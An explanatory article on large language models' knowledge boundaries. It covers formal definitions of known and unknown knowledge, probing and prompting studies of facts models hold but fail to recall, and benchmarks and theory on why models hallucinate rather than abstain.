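# Knowledge boundaries of large language models: what models know and what they can express

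## The four kinds of knowledge and how they are defined

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing, adjusting billions of internal numbers, called parameters, until its predictions fit that writing. Without a search engine or a document to read from, the model can supply only the information about the world that it can produce from these parameters. Researchers call the limit of this information the model's knowledge boundary, and they say the model "knows" a fact if the fact lies inside that boundary.

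A model's parameters cannot be checked like a list of facts. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) reviews work suggesting that a fact has no single location in the parameters and that different subsets of them can encode the same fact. An observer can see only how the model responds to a prompt, the text a user enters. After any prompt, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the probability of an answer of several words is the product of the probabilities at each step. The software then takes the most probable word at each step or draws one at random, weighted by probability. A wrong answer therefore reflects the probabilities after one particular wording, and the right answer may have been almost as probable.

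*How Can We Know What Language Models Know?* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2019) shows that a model's answer can depend on how the prompt is worded. Given "DirectX is developed by", BERT, an early model that fills in blanks, ranked Intel first at about 35% and the correct answer, Microsoft, second at 11%. With "created by" instead, Microsoft beat Intel by less than one percentage point. When the blank came at the start of a sentence about who released DirectX, Microsoft ranked first at 17%. The paper concludes that any single prompt gives only a lower bound on what a model knows. Combining many prompts for each of 41 relations between things raised the same model's accuracy from 31.1% to 39.6%. Far stronger models also fail to express some of what they know. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports that systems such as Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-5 encode 95–98% of the facts tested but fail to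 recall 26–34% of them directly.

A model can fail a question because it never stored the fact, because the question's wording did not bring the fact out, or because nobody has the answer. In *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) turned this distinction into a formal scheme of four classes. The paper is a survey, first posted in December 2024 and published at the ACL conference on computational linguistics in July 2025. It covers why these boundaries are worth studying, how to find them, and how to repair the failures that occur at them.

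Researchers study knowledge boundaries because models behave badly in several ways. Misleading text in the prompt can make a model get a fact wrong even though it knows it. A model may also present a falsehood as fact (hallucination), or give arbitrary or one-sided replies where no settled answer exists. To find the boundaries, researchers estimate a model's uncertainty, check whether its confidence matches its accuracy (calibration), or train probes, which are small classifiers that read its internal activity. The definitions matter because the remedy depends on the class, and a fact in the wrong class gets the wrong remedy. Better prompts help with facts the model knows, and outside documents or further training help with facts it lacks. Where no answer exists, the model can refuse or ask the user a question.

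### The two schemes behind the survey

The older of the two is a grid of knowns and unknowns. US Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld made its vocabulary famous at a Pentagon briefing in February 2002, though American defence engineers had used parts of it since the 1960s. According to his memoir, *Known and Unknown*, a journalist had brought up reports suggesting that there was no link between Saddam Hussein's government and terrorists seeking weapons of mass destruction. Rumsfeld replied by distinguishing known knowns, known unknowns and unknown unknowns. He left out the grid's fourth cell, the unknown known.

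AI researchers adopted the grid but did not always use the same axes. In *Knowledge of Knowledge*, Amayuelas, Wong and colleagues (2023) sort things by whether we are aware of them and whether we understand them. The boiling point of water is a known known, and the number of planets in the universe is a known unknown. How to tell one's stomach to digest is an unknown known, and the workings of gravity were an unknown unknown before anyone discovered it. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Zhangyue Yin, Sun and colleagues (2023) use one axis for what a model has in memory and the other for its ability to comprehend and use it. An unknown known is then something the model has stored but does not use, though step-by-step reasoning might help it do so.

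In *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024) compare what an assistant knows with what it believes it knows. To measure this, they sampled ten answers to each question and, in their main setting, counted the answer as known only if all ten were right. They use "unknown knowns" for questions that the assistant could answer but refuses to. The same term is also used for something quite different, facts that a model gives under one wording of a question but not another. Li and colleagues object that the four-part grid is conceptual and lacks a formal definition.

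*Benchmarking Knowledge Boundary for Large Language Models* (Xunjian Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the formal definitions. Benchmarks usually ask each question in only one or a few wordings, and scores change with the wording, so the paper defines knowledge over all wordings. A piece of knowledge *k* is prompt-agnostic if the model gives every correct answer a probability above a threshold ε, itself above 0.5, on every question that expresses *k*. It is unanswerable if the probability is below ε for every correct answer on every such question, and prompt-sensitive in all other cases. The model's knowledge boundary encloses its prompt-agnostic and prompt-sensitive knowledge.

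A threshold above one half is demanding, because the correct answer must be more probable than all the others combined. BERT's fact about DirectX fails on all three wordings, even though Microsoft ranked first on two of them. Jiang and colleagues would count the fact as known, because they require only that the correct answer rank first. Xunjian Yin and colleagues also set a rule, "Truthfulness", that does not appear in their formulas. It requires a reworded prompt to keep the original question's meaning, subject and relation. They needed the rule because they searched automatically for the wording most likely to produce each answer.

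### Three boundaries and four classes

Li and colleagues made two additions to the 2024 scheme. They added an outer boundary around human knowledge, because the scheme covers one model at a time and so cannot distinguish a fact that this model lacks from a question that nobody can answer. They also separated all the phrasings of a fact from those that somebody has tried, since nobody can test every wording.

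In their notation $\mathcal{K}$ is the whole set of knowledge that humans have, and $k$ is one piece of it. $Q_k$ is the set of question-and-answer pairs that express $k$, and $\hat{Q}_k$ is the tested subset of those pairs. $P_\theta(a \mid q)$ is the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives answer $a$ to question $q$. Three boundaries follow, each enclosing the one before:

- The outward knowledge boundary encloses what the model answers correctly on every tested phrasing.
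- The parametric knowledge boundary encloses what the model holds in its parameters, as at least one phrasing, tested or not, would show.
- The universal knowledge boundary encloses what humans know and can put as a question with an answer.

The boundaries mark off four classes. Prompt-agnostic known knowledge lies inside the outward boundary:

$$K_{\mathrm{PAK}} = \{k \in \mathcal{K} : P_\theta(a \mid q) > \epsilon \ \text{for all}\ (q, a) \in \hat{Q}_k\}$$

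In words: on every tested phrasing, the probability of the correct answer exceeds the threshold. Prompt-sensitive known knowledge lies between the outward and the parametric boundary:

$$K_{\mathrm{PSK}} = \{k \in \mathcal{K} : P_\theta(a \mid q) > \epsilon \ \text{for some}\ (q, a) \in Q_k,\ \text{and}\ P_\theta(a \mid q) < \epsilon \ \text{for some}\ (q, a) \in \hat{Q}_k\}$$

Some phrasing, tested or untested, brings the answer out, and at least one tested phrasing fails to. Model-specific unknown knowledge lies outside the parametric boundary but inside the universal one:

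$$K_{\mathrm{MSU}} = \{k \in \mathcal{K} : P_\theta(a \mid q) < \epsilon \ \text{for all}\ (q, a) \in Q_k\}$$

No phrasing whatever brings the answer out of this model, though humans have it. Model-agnostic unknown knowledge lies beyond the universal boundary:

$$K_{\mathrm{MAU}} = \{k \in \mathcal{K} \mid Q_k = \emptyset\}$$

No question-and-answer pair exists for this kind of knowledge. People can ask whether there is life elsewhere in the universe, for example, but they don't know the answer, so they have nothing to check a model's reply against.

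### A worked case

Suppose an invented bridge, the Harrow Bridge, opened in 1931, and there are exactly four ways to ask for the year. An experimenter tries three of them and never thinks of the fourth. The threshold is 0.5. The table shows the probability that each of four models assigns to "1931".

| Model | Tested 1 | Tested 2 | Tested 3 | Untested | Class under the formulas | What the experimenter records |
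|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.3 | Prompt-agnostic known | Prompt-agnostic known |
| B | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.6 | any value | Prompt-sensitive known | Prompt-sensitive known |
| C | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | Model-specific unknown | Model-specific unknown |
| D | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | Prompt-sensitive known | Model-specific unknown |

Model A keeps its label only because nobody tried the fourth wording, on which it would have failed. Li and colleagues acknowledge this by distinguishing "truly" prompt-agnostic knowledge from the approximation that a limited set of phrasings allows. Models C and D matter more because the experimenter sees identical results for both and records the same verdict, which is right for C but wrong for D. Testing more phrasings would reduce the risk of error but not eliminate it, because real questions have no fixed list of wordings. Finite testing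 can therefore show that a model possesses a fact, but never that it lacks one.

Even a correct answer may not show that a model possesses a piece of knowledge. Jiang and colleagues found that more than half of the correct answers in their test data on people's native languages were "French". A prompt whose wording nudges a model towards "French" will make it appear to know the answer in all those cases.

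### Faults in the formulas

None of the objections that follow comes from the survey itself; they result from reading its formulas literally.

The set $\mathcal{K}$ contains what humans know, and all four classes are subsets of it. This contradicts the definition of model-agnostic unknown knowledge as knowledge that humans do not have. Read literally, the definition makes the class either empty or a set of things that people know but cannot put into a question and answer, such as how it feels to balance a bicycle. Xunjian Yin and colleagues avoided this problem by starting from the set of all conceivable knowledge.

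The definitions also have a problem when $Q_k$ is empty. $\hat{Q}_k$ is then empty too, and because any statement about every member of an empty set is true in logic, the "for all" conditions for prompt-agnostic known and model-specific unknown knowledge both hold. A question that nobody can answer would count both as one the model answers on every phrasing and as one it fails on every phrasing. Li and colleagues say in their text that $Q_k$ is non-empty for model-specific unknown knowledge, but the formula omits this condition.

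Both faults are easy to fix by starting from a wider universe, putting every item that has no phrasing in the model-agnostic class alone, and requiring at least one tested phrasing for every other item. The formulas also need to cover a probability of exactly ε, since they currently cover only values above and below it. With these changes, the four classes cover everything and do not overlap.

Deciding what counts as a phrasing is harder. Consider the prompt "The Harrow Bridge opened in 1931. When did the Harrow Bridge open?" Any competent model will answer correctly. If that prompt belongs to $Q_k$, every fact that fits into a prompt lies inside every model's parametric boundary, and model-specific unknown knowledge almost disappears. Li and colleagues cannot intend this, because they recommend supplying outside documents when a model lacks a fact. But their formulas do not exclude it, and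 they did not adopt Xunjian Yin and colleagues' rule that a prompt must keep the meaning of the question. Misleading prompts create the opposite problem. The survey treats a model misled by false context as a case of prompt-sensitive known knowledge. If prompts with false statements count as phrasings, a persistent enough tester could move almost any fact out of the prompt-agnostic class.

The formulas also define what a model knows by what it outputs, although the parametric boundary is supposed to describe what the parameters hold. *Inside-Out* (2025) defines knowledge without relying on a single generated answer, and reports an extreme case in which a model "perfectly knows" an answer yet is very unlikely to produce it even once in repeated sampling. Li and colleagues would have to class such a fact as unknown unless a differently worded prompt elicited it.

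In their survey, Li and colleagues suggest how their classes map onto the grid of knowns and unknowns. Prompt-agnostic knowledge corresponds to the known knowns, prompt-sensitive knowledge to the unknown knowns, and their two unknown classes together to the known unknowns. They leave the unknown unknowns undefined. But in the versions of the grid that Amayuelas and Cheng and their colleagues use, the second axis is awareness, which no formula in the survey measures. Each formula uses only the probability of the correct answer. If the correct answer is "1931", and one model confidently replies "1925" while another replies "I don't know", the formulas put both in the same class as long as neither gives "1931" more than a 0.1 chance on any phrasing. That difference matters to a user, and the grid was meant to capture it. The formulas also can't distinguish a model that refuses a question it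 could answer from one that doesn't know the answer, because refusal and ignorance both lower the probability of the correct answer.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that they never define a piece of knowledge. They treat $k$ as an abstraction that a set of questions and answers represents, and they refer readers to *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024), which translates five philosophical definitions of knowledge into conditions on language models. The choice of definition affects how a piece of knowledge is classified. A model may complete "The capital of Germany is" with Berlin but answer Hamburg when the same question is worded more clumsily. Under the survey's formulas, this is prompt-sensitive *known* knowledge. Under the strictest of the five definitions, the model does not know the capital, because that definition also requires it to accept whatever follows from a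 belief and hold nothing that contradicts it. Fierro and colleagues also ask whether a model can know that Lionel Messi plays for Inter Miami if it does not know that he lives in Miami. They surveyed 100 philosophers and computer scientists about the competing definitions, and the two professions preferred different ones.

*Probing the Knowledge Boundary* (2026) later tried to fix the unit of knowledge by defining a "knowledge atom" as a discrete, verifiable statement that belongs to exactly one of three categories from a standard scheme in education research. It defines the boundary as the set of all valid atoms that a fixed questioning procedure could extract from a model, given unlimited interaction. This makes knowledge countable, but it also makes the boundary depend on the procedure. In practice, the questioning stops once new atoms add less than 1% to the total, or after 15 rounds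 at the latest, so the results again reflect only the questions asked rather than all those that could be asked.

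## Facts a model holds but does not always produce

To show that a fact is prompt-sensitive known knowledge, researchers need evidence that the model holds it even though its ordinary answer is wrong. They have looked for this evidence in constructed prompts, in the model's internal activity, and in its replies when given the passage it probably learned the fact from. With each method, researchers have found a gap between what models store and what they produce, but their estimates of its size and explanations of its cause differ.

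### Searching for a better prompt

Xunjian Yin and colleagues put their 2024 definitions to work with an algorithm that starts from an ordinary question and alters it until the model gives the right answer. A model represents each word fragment as a list of numbers, called an embedding. The algorithm shifts the prompt's embeddings in the direction that most raises the probability of the answer, and replaces an embedding with a real word fragment once the two are close enough. It tries to minimise

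$$\Phi(X) = L(X, A) + \lambda_1 R(X, Q) + \lambda_2 \delta(X)$$

where $X$ is the altered prompt, $Q$ the original question and $A$ the right answer. $L$ is large when the model is unlikely to produce $A$. $R$ grows as the model's internal representation of $X$ moves away from that of $Q$, so it penalises drift in meaning. $\delta$ penalises embeddings that match no real word fragment, and the two weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the balance.

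On PARAREL, a collection of facts with several hand-written phrasings each, LLaMA2 produced 34.4% of the answers when prompted with one random phrasing, 54.8% when success on any phrasing counted, and 71.4% with the search. GPT-2, a much weaker model, produced 9.3%, 18.2% and 47.7% under the same three conditions.

A search that works backwards from the answer might force the model to produce it even if the model had not stored the fact. To test this, Yin and colleagues ran the same search on false facts. LLaMA2 gave the false answer in 3.4% of cases, almost the same as the 3.3% found with several ordinary phrasings. With AutoPrompt, an older search method that does not penalize changes in meaning, the model gave the false answer in 88.4% of cases.

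This control rules out brute force but not hints. A hint toward a false answer usually has to overcome the true answer stored in the model, whereas a small hint may be enough to produce a true answer. One successful search turned "Isatis tinctoria is a source of" into "Isatis tinctoria, a source of the natural dye". A model that had never connected the plant with indigo might guess it from the last two words. Human judges found that 83.3% of a sample of LLaMA2's altered prompts kept the original meaning, so about one in six did not. The search was also less necessary than it looks, because LLaMA2 reached 67.0% when the researchers put a few solved examples before the ordinary phrasings.

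### Reading the answer from inside the model

*Inside-Out* defines knowledge as the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. For a question $q$, let $\Omega$ be the set of all pairs of one correct answer $a$ and one plausible wrong answer $\tilde{a}$, and let $S$ be any method of scoring answers. The model's knowledge under that method is the share of pairs in the right order:

$$K_q(S) = \frac{1}{|\Omega|} \sum_{(a, \tilde{a}) \in \Omega} \mathbb{1}\left[S(q, a) > S(q, \tilde{a})\right]$$

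One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its model number with a BMW engine. Pairing each of two correct answers ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") with each of four wrong ones gives eight pairs. Gemma was more likely to write the correct answer than the wrong one in three of the eight pairs. When asked whether each answer was correct, it gave the correct one a higher probability of "yes" in five pairs. A probe trained on its internal activity scored the correct answer higher in all eight.

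The researchers repeated this comparison on Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B with about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, whose answers are hard to guess. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question, used another language model to grade them, and manually added the right answer where sampling had missed it. On average, the probe's score was 40% higher in relative terms than the best score from output probabilities. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama. For 9% of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it in 1,000 attempts.

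These figures measure hidden knowledge only if the probe detects facts the model already holds, rather than learning them during its own training. The researchers kept test questions out of the training set. For relations such as marriage, they also removed cases where a person named in a question in one set was the answer to a question in the other. They used a linear probe, which limits what the probe can compute on its own. They trained it on questions the model had answered correctly, pairing each right answer with a wrong one sampled from the same model. The probe therefore had to distinguish between answers to the same question and could not succeed just by identifying easy questions.

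In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked a very small model whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises, and it answered "yes" every time. A probe ranked valid conclusions above corrupted ones 96% of the time, but the model's own output probabilities did so 89% of the time. The information had reached the output, but a general bias towards "yes" kept it from affecting the answers. Moving the cut-off between "yes" and "no" raised accuracy from 50% to 81%.

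A uniform bias cannot explain the *Inside-Out* gap, because adding the same amount to every candidate's score leaves the ranking unchanged. A more serious problem is their finding that, when models wrote free answers, ten features of the visible text predicted correctness at least as well as the probes did. Part of a probe's score may therefore come from how correct answers tend to look. The *Inside-Out* training set could encourage this, since it pairs the model's most probable answer with one drawn at high randomness.

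Open training data allows a partial check on whether a probe reads a model's knowledge or supplies its own. *LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested OLMo 2, a family of models whose whole training corpus is public. On multiple-choice questions about rare facts from that corpus, internal signals reached 84%, while the models' expressed answers reached 54%. On events after the training data ended, a linear probe of the largest model fell to about 51%, against 71–78% on material the model had seen. A probe that supplied its own knowledge should not have fallen so far, but the comparison is imperfect because *LUMOS* kept only those later questions that the models consistently failed.

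### Asking in the original context

Probes need access to a model's internals, which is not available for the leading commercial systems. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Nitay Calderon and colleagues at Google Research and the Technion therefore defined storage by a model's behaviour. They took facts from Wikipedia, such as the name of the bassist who formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again. To test encoding, they gave a model the passage up to the bassist's name, typically about 100 words, and had it either finish the sentence or answer a question about it. To test knowledge, they removed the passage and asked two direct questions, whose answer was the bassist, and two reverse questions, whose answer was the band.

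The model answered each question eight times, and $g(q)$ is the share of its gradable answers that were correct. With $\mathcal{E}_f$ for the two encoding tasks and $Q_f$ for the four questions, the conditions for a fact $f$ are

$$\text{encoded: } \exists q \in \mathcal{E}_f,\ g(q) > 0.5 \qquad\qquad \text{known: } \forall q \in Q_f,\ g(q) > 0.5$$

Their benchmark, WikiProfile, has 2,150 facts. They ran 13 models on it with and without thinking (the intermediate text a model writes before its final answer). The table gives percentages of all facts for five of the models.

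| Model | Encoded | Recalled directly | Recalled only with thinking | Encoded but not recalled either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 98.1 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 17.6 |
| Gemma3-27B | 76.4 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 |
| Gemma3-1B | 14.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 |

Making a model larger does not by itself close the gap between encoding and recall. Within the Gemma3 family, larger models store far more facts, but the share of facts they store and cannot recall also grows. The newest models in the study, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, are no longer the strongest, but newer models do not necessarily do better, since GPT-5.2 scored below GPT-5 on every measure in the table.

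Part of the gap comes from the definitions. A fact counts as encoded after one success in two tries, but as known only after four successes in four. A model that passed each test independently with a 90% chance would encode 99% of the facts and know only 66%, with no special weakness in recall. The published results for GPT-5 allow a rough correction. Of the facts it encodes, GPT-5 recalls 82.9% on both direct questions, 74% on both reverse questions and about 65% on all four, so it recalls about 92% in at least one direction. Most of the facts counted in its headline failure rate are therefore ones it can recall in only one direction.

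### Wording, context and direction

Phrasing mattered least in WikiProfile, although the survey treats it as central to this class. Calderon and colleagues wrote each question once in words close to Wikipedia's and once as an ordinary user might ask it. They found no significant difference between the two versions in 104 statistical comparisons, after correcting for the number of tests.

LLaMA2's jump from 34% to 55% on PARAREL seems to contradict this, though scoring may explain part of the jump. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models with 12 prompt templates and blamed much of the reported sensitivity to prompt wording on rigid scoring, which rejects correct answers phrased in unexpected ways. But some of this sensitivity is real. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reviews evidence including a 45-point difference between the best and worst prompts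 for Llama-2-70B-chat, and notes that models trained to follow instructions still do worse on unfamiliar wordings.

The WikiProfile comparisons also concern overall success rates. If rewording made a model stop producing 50 facts and start producing 50 others, the rates would be equal, but all 100 facts would be prompt-sensitive by the survey's definition. The result shows that neither style of question works better in general, but it does not show that wording never matters.

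Context made a large difference, but the reason is less clear. A 100-word passage may recreate the conditions under which the model learned the fact, or it may supply clues that let the model infer the answer. The passage on Love and Money, for example, names the other three founders and the city, which leaves fewer possible answers. Calderon and colleagues chose answers that were hard to guess and switched thinking off for these tests. Given the same passages, Gemma3-1B completed only 14% of the facts, so the text alone does not reveal the answers. A stronger model might still infer more from the same clues, in which case some of the rise in "encoding" with size would be better inference. Passages about events after a model's training would help to separate recall from inference.

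*On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) uses a much smaller cue: only the first word fragment of the right answer, which the model must then complete. As a control, the paper uses equally probable first fragments of wrong answers of the same type.

Popularity clearly affected recall. Gemini-3-Pro encoded 94.5% of facts from the least-visited fifth of Wikipedia pages and 99.5% from the most-visited fifth. Of the facts it encoded, it directly recalled 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones. Earlier researchers had usually attributed errors about rare facts to models' failure to store them.

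Even the rare facts in this test come from Wikipedia, which developers are likely to favour in training. The strongest models' high encoding rates are therefore weak evidence about facts that appear only in a local newspaper or a technical manual, and the older explanation may still be right for those.

A model that has learned a fact in one direction often fails when asked about it in reverse, a problem called the reversal curse. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping the two names in a fact does not always produce a valid question. "Which film premiered at the 18th Rome Film Festival?" has many answers, so Calderon and colleagues added the director's name to make the answer unique.

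All but one of the 13 models recalled fewer facts on reverse questions than on direct ones. The disadvantage disappeared when the models had four options to choose from, and nine models did better on the reverse questions. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models hold the link in both directions but fail to recall it in the reverse direction.

The test does not fully support that conclusion. A model that sees "Love and Money" among the options can check it in the forward direction, from the band to its bassist, without having stored a link from the bassist to the band. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, studied training methods that reduce the reversal curse. They found little sign of a single stored fact that serves both directions, and their results are consistent with the models storing each direction separately. If the large commercial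 models work the same way, some reverse failures do occur because the reverse link was never stored.

### How thinking helps recall

In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly, and less than 20% of the facts they had not encoded. The gains were largest where direct recall was weakest. For GPT-5, thinking cut the difference between direct and reverse questions from nine points to two. Models trained to think also became more consistent, so they were not just producing a wider range of guesses. The Gemma3 models, which were not trained to think and were only told to reason step by step, became more likely to find the right answer at least once but gave it less reliably.

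This is odd because a question about a band's bassist has no steps to reason through. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found two causes, one of which is extra computation. When they replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's thinking with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length, accuracy on a set of hard factual questions was 26.2%, compared with 20.6% without thinking. Beyond about 2,000 word fragments, more filler made the results worse.

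The other cause is that related facts prime the model to produce the answer. The model failed to name the tenth king of Nepal with thinking off, but with thinking on, it listed the kings in order and reached the right one. It also succeeded with thinking off when it was given that list without the statement naming the tenth king. Such priming may also explain some of the effect of WikiProfile's passages, which surround the missing answer with related facts.

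The model has to generate these related facts itself, and some of them are false. On the same set of hard questions, 41.4% of the thinking texts with only correct facts led to a right answer, compared with 26.4% of those with at least one false fact. Harder questions lead to more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller difference remained when Gekhman and colleagues compared texts written for the same question.

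### What the remedies can achieve

*Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* lists four ways to help a model produce these facts: better prompts, step-by-step reasoning, self-correction and changes to decoding, the process that turns the model's internal activity into words.

Rewording a question seems to be the weakest way to improve a prompt. Yin and colleagues' search needs the right answer as its target, so it can measure what a model knows but can't help a user who doesn't already have the answer. In WikiProfile, neither style of wording was generally better. A user can do more by adding related facts to the prompt, or by asking in the direction in which the model probably learned the fact.

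Step-by-step reasoning has the best evidence behind it, at least for models trained to use it. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) compared four such models with and without an instruction to think step by step, and concluded that they do not reason their best on recall questions by default. Checking the intermediate facts also helps. Gekhman and colleagues calculated that keeping only thinking texts whose facts were all correct would raise accuracy on the hard questions from 27.9% to 31.3%, though their checker used web search.

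Self-correction depends on whether the model can recognise its own mistakes. In Ye and colleagues' tests, the largest OLMo 2 model judged its own answers correctly about 80–84% of the time on material from its training data, and the smallest only 28–34%. On later events, the largest model's accuracy fell to about 54%. A large model can therefore check itself fairly well on facts it holds but does not always produce, but it cannot reliably tell which questions involve such facts. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) warns that repeated self-correction is not guaranteed to remove errors.

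Altered decoding works best when the right answer is already among the candidates. In *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025), probes consistently picked the right option more often than the models did, which leaves room for methods that steer the output towards the internal signal. Open-ended questions are harder. In *Inside-Out*, using a probe to choose among 1,000 sampled answers raised accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the sample had always included the right answer.

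Further training can change which facts a model produces. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's correct answers, makes the model reliably recall facts it previously recalled only rarely, without adding new ones. Because the method can only reward correct answers that the model already produces occasionally, it probably would not recover answers that never appear in 1,000 attempts. Training can also make recall worse. In *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026), training a model on a specialist subject cut its score on TriviaQA, a test of open factual questions, from 65.0% to 44.0%, while its scores on two multiple-choice tests held steady or rose slightly.

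## Facts a particular model lacks

Model-specific unknown knowledge consists of facts that humans have but a given model lacks, so no wording of a question can bring them out. Models often guess when asked for such a fact. They should instead look it up or say that they don't know, which they can do only if they have some sign that the fact is missing.

### How often models guess

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures guessing with 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. An automated system built on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and removed those that were easy or ambiguous. Models answer without search or documents and are told that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. Another language model grades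 each reply as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. For example, one question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The correct answer is 24.8, "25" is partly correct, and 28.0 is incorrect.

If $c$, $p$, $i$ and $a$ are the numbers of correct, partly correct, incorrect and unattempted questions, the two main measures are

$$\text{index} = 100 \cdot \frac{c - i}{c + p + i + a} \qquad\qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p + i + a}$$

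The hallucination rate covers only the questions a model did not get right, so it is easy to misread. GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting had a rate of 81% when the benchmark launched in November 2025. Out of every 100 questions, it answered 39 correctly and gave wrong answers to 81% of the other 61, or about 49. The remaining 12 were abstentions or partly correct answers. Its index was therefore about −10. A model that declined every question would have scored 0 and ranked fourth of the 36 models in the test.

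In autumn 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gave a hallucination rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. For its main rivals, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, both at high effort. The firm's results page, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, also lists the index, now renamed the net score, for some models. With a net score $N$ and a hallucination rate $h$ written as a fraction, the percentage of correct answers is $(N + 100h)/(1 + h)$. The table uses this formula for the two newer models. Its figures are per 100 questions, and some rows don't add up to exactly 100 because of rounding.

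| Model and effort | Version | Hallucination rate | Correct | Wrong | Partly correct or abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 1 | 81% | 39 | 49 | 12 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 1 | 49% | 36 | 31 | 33 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 1.1 | 50% | 65 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 1.1 | 11% | 59 | 5 | 37 |

The drop from GPT-5's 81% to GPT-6.2 Astra's 59% does not measure progress, because the test changed in between. For version 1.1, a set of 3,000 questions from October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, added new ones, corrected others and switched to a different grading model. It warns against comparing scores directly across the versions.

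In version 1.1, Claude Opus 5.5 gave about 7 more correct answers per 100 questions than Gemini 4 Carbon, and about 13 more wrong ones. Carbon is the better choice if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a correct answer does good. A low rate alone is little evidence of how much a model knows. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, 1%, in an earlier set of results from Artificial Analysis. That rate means it abstained or gave a partly correct answer on 99% of the questions it did not get right.

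AA-Omniscience cannot distinguish a fact the model lacks from one it holds but failed to recall. It uses each question only once, in one wording, and GPT-5 failed to recall many of the Wikipedia facts it had encoded. Some of its 61 misses are therefore probably prompt-sensitive known knowledge, though nobody knows how many. The same problem arises when a model abstains. In an example from the grading instructions, a model is asked who first proposed a thought experiment about fake barns, and it replies that it does not know but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. The reply counts as not attempted, even though Ginet is correct.

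### Why models guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace guessing to two stages of a model's development. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to imitate a large body of text. This stage leads to errors about facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, because the model cannot work them out from anything else. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

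Their proof turns the model into a judge of true and false statements. Let $\mathcal{V}$ be the set of valid statements and $\mathcal{E}$ the set of plausible errors. The judge accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$. Suppose it faces an even mix of valid statements and errors and misjudges a share $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ of them. The share of errors in the text that the model itself generates then satisfies

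$$\text{err} \ge 2 \cdot \text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

where $\delta$ measures how far the model's probabilities depart from the actual frequencies in the training text. Pretraining tends to make $\delta$ small. The middle term is small too when there are many ways to be wrong, and each birthday has 364 wrong dates. If the model has never seen a set of birthdays, the judge does little better than a coin toss, $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is near one half, and nearly every date the model produces will be wrong.

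A method that goes back to Alan Turing can estimate how many facts fall into this group. The share of observations that occur exactly once in a sample approximates the probability that the next observation will be new. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a freshly pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The proof assumes error-free training text, so real models may do worse.

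A model that always replies "I don't know" escapes this bound but no longer imitates the text. Later training could therefore teach a model to abstain. Kalai and colleagues argue that it often fails to do so because of how developers score their models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for an error or an abstention. A guess with probability $p$ of being correct then earns $p$ points on average, so guessing never lowers a model's score. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the researchers checked gave no credit for "I don't know".

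They propose to subtract $t/(1-t)$ points for each error and to state the threshold $t$ in the question. The expected score from answering is then

$$p - (1 - p)\,\frac{t}{1 - t} = \frac{p - t}{1 - t}$$

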